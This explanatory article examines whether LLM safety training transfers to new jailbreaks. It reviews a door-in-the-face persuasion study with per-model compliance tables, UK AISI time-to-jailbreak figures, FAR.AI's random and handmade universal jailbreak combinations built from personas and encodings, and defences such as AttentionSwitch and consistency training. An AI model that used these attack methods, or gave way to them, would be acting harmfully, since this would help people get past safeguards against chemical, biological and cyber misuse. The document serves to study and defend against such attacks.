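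Selection can also make newer models look more resistant to jailbreaks than they are. A jailbreak that happens to work well on the model its inventors used will, on average, work less well on other models, including a later one whose developer had never heard of it.

### One gap is enough for an attacker

For security, the failures don't matter, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. If each new idea independently has a 5% chance of working, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one success after 14 ideas and a 95% chance after 59.

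Published attacks are good evidence that safety training has gaps, but poor evidence of how often it transfers to new techniques. Estimating that rate requires counting the attacks that fail as well as those that succeed. A model that refuses 95% of new techniques has learned something general, even though a patient attacker will still break it.

### A persuasion technique that mostly failed

One technique with published failures is door-in-the-face, a persuasion method from social psychology. The persuader makes a request so large that the other person refuses, then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found a much weaker effect.

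*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models' pretraining data almost certainly described it, but earlier jailbreak research had tried it only as a single message, with no real refusal before the smaller request. The models' developers therefore had little reason to train against the full version.

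Each conversation ended with the same small request. In one condition, nothing came before it. In the others, the model first refused a larger version of the request, answered a harmless question on the same topic, or refused a large request on an unrelated topic. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other developers both classified it that way.

Jordan took one set of requests from ten public benchmarks. For each of six models, the set contained requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so persuasion could raise its compliance. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger request. Compliance rose most on GPT-5 mini, by 4.0 percentage points, and fell by 13.3 points on Anthropic's Opus 5.

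This is a weak null result. The sets had between 9 and 144 requests per model, and each model received each request once per condition. For an average set of about 66 requests, the standard error of the difference could be nearly 9 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of 10 points. This part of the study also left out the benchmarks' most harmful requests. The result shows that the technique isn't a powerful general jailbreak, but it can't rule out a small effect.

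The other set had 60 questions that asked only for a verdict, such as which institution of a given kind most deserves a particular criticism. The larger version asked the model to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. The table shows the share of small requests that each model answered, with 600 conversations per cell.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request | Change from asking directly |
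|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 points |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 points |
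| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 points |

The technique worked on four of the five Anthropic models tested. It backfired on the fifth, Haiku 4.5, and on the largest models from OpenAI and Google. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance.

Jordan attributes the difference between the two sets mainly to what an answer would provide. Most of the refused benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the verdict questions asked only for an opinion. To test this, Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them on all four attempts, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. So these refusals depended much more on the content of the answer than on the conversation before the request, which is what a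 developer would want refusal training to teach. The past-tense attack often changes requests in a similar way.

Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their previous reply. A model that has refused to call a ranking objective can still offer a modest opinion without contradicting itself, but a model that has refused to write malicious code would contradict itself by writing a shorter malicious program. Behaviour alone can't confirm this explanation, which also doesn't account for why model families react so differently.

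The opposite technique, foot-in-the-door, builds from a small request to a larger one, as Crescendo does. In studies that Jordan cites, its average success rate as a jailbreak is 84% to 94%. A researcher who tried both techniques while looking for jailbreaks would probably have published only the foot-in-the-door result. Even Jordan's null result appeared alongside a striking 36.5-point gain.

### Measuring effort

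Testers can avoid much of the selection problem by setting out to break a particular model and recording how long they spend on it. If they fail, the time they spent is still informative.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. The institute's experts searched each one for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find one in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

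The two times measure different kinds of work. For the earlier system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its inventors spent. For the later one, the expert had to invent a new attack, which explains part of the fortyfold rise. The later system's safeguards did stop the easier method of reusing a public attack, but the new attack still got through.

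Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* and notes that the attackers improve too. If they were more skilled when they tested the later system, the comparison understates how much harder it was to break. The institute also chose which two systems to show.

The improvement is only partly evidence about safety training, because the institute credits extra monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks as well as better training. According to Davies, a universal jailbreak for one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Protection in one subject evidently did not spread to the others, perhaps because developers built some of the filters for biology alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests filters of this kind, also asks attackers to report how long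 each jailbreak took to develop and counts the total queries they submitted.

A newer test by the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI counts failures directly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak components, such as personas, encodings and invented earlier exchanges, mostly from public sources. These can form over 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed another 500 by hand. In July 2026 the researchers compared four companies' flagship models on all 1,500 combinations, using requests from five threat areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

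| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by hand | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of those made by hand. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The components were the same, so the difference comes from the red-teamer's choice of what to combine. How often safety training transfers therefore depends on who proposes the new techniques, even for one model.

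The zeros are good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist this kind of attack, but some of these attacks could still work. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of such combinations work, which could still be up to about 300,000 of the 100 million. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, so the researchers may have missed some universal jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that finding none "is not a certificate of safety". The researchers also did not test attacks that revise themselves in response to the target's answers, which can be especially effective against the most robust models.

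Nearly all the combinations were probably new, but few of their components were, so the test is closer to interpolation than to extrapolation. It also can't distinguish a model's refusals from blocks by its developer's filters. The results for two versions of Grok suggest that some improvements are narrow. Ten of the handmade combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as vulnerable or more so in the other four areas.

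### Defences tested on attacks they never saw

Researchers can also create novelty on purpose, by training a defence without examples of some attack family and then testing it on that family.

*AttentionSwitch* is the clearest recent case. The defence strengthens or weakens the output of a fifth of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, without changing the model's weights. Its training needed only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The researchers tested it on five open models with nine kinds of prompt, eight of them jailbreaks. The defended models rejected over 96% of these prompts, whether or not the harmful training examples included handwritten jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. Without the defence, the models rejected about 71%.

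The near-tie between the two versions is less informative than it looks. Six of the eight kinds of jailbreak, including a variant of GCG, rely on strings that a program optimizes, so the average mostly reflects a single principle. Still, the version trained only on plain requests performed strongly on the other two kinds, rejecting about 94% of handwritten jailbreaks and about 94% of those from PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language.

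The defence did worse against attackers who could respond to it. The version trained only on plain requests rejected about 95% of ready-made GCG and PAIR prompts. When the researchers ran both methods directly against the defended models, rejection fell to 85%, and nearly three times as many attacks got through.

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a request the same way whether or not it is wrapped in a jailbreak. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but complied with when they were wrapped in a jailbreak. They then fine-tuned the model to answer each wrapped request with its original refusal. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked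 harmful.

The researchers tested the model on both jailbreaks it had seen in training and ones it hadn't, without separating the results. If a tenth of the test prompts used unseen jailbreaks and all the attacks that still succeeded were among them, the attack success rate on unseen jailbreaks would be 29%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far the training extends.

Testing a defence on a known attack family withheld from training gives weaker evidence than testing it on a new one, even when the researchers withhold it carefully. They know the family while they design the defence, so they can choose the method, settings and stopping point that do well on the attacks they have in mind. *AttentionSwitch* tuned its settings on 30 harmful prompts, 20 of which were handwritten jailbreaks or GCG prompts. The version trained only on plain requests used the same settings, so some information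 about attacks reached it indirectly. The leak is probably small, since the tuning fixed only a few numbers.

A larger problem is that all the attack families used in the test were public by 2023, before Meta released Llama 3.1 and Google released Gemma 3, two of the five underlying models. The defence was also trained on refusals that each model already produced, so it may partly have strengthened resistance that the models' developers had taught with examples of the same attacks.

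Selective publication makes safety training look too narrow in the literature on attacks but too general in the literature on defences. A researcher whose defence fails on the withheld family of attacks may never publish the result.

A stricter test would fix the defence first, then run every attack that researchers publish over the following year. Piet and colleagues did something similar with their frozen jailbreak detector, although users had written the attacks in that test to beat ChatGPT. The new attacks would still be selected for having beaten some model, but not for having beaten this defence.
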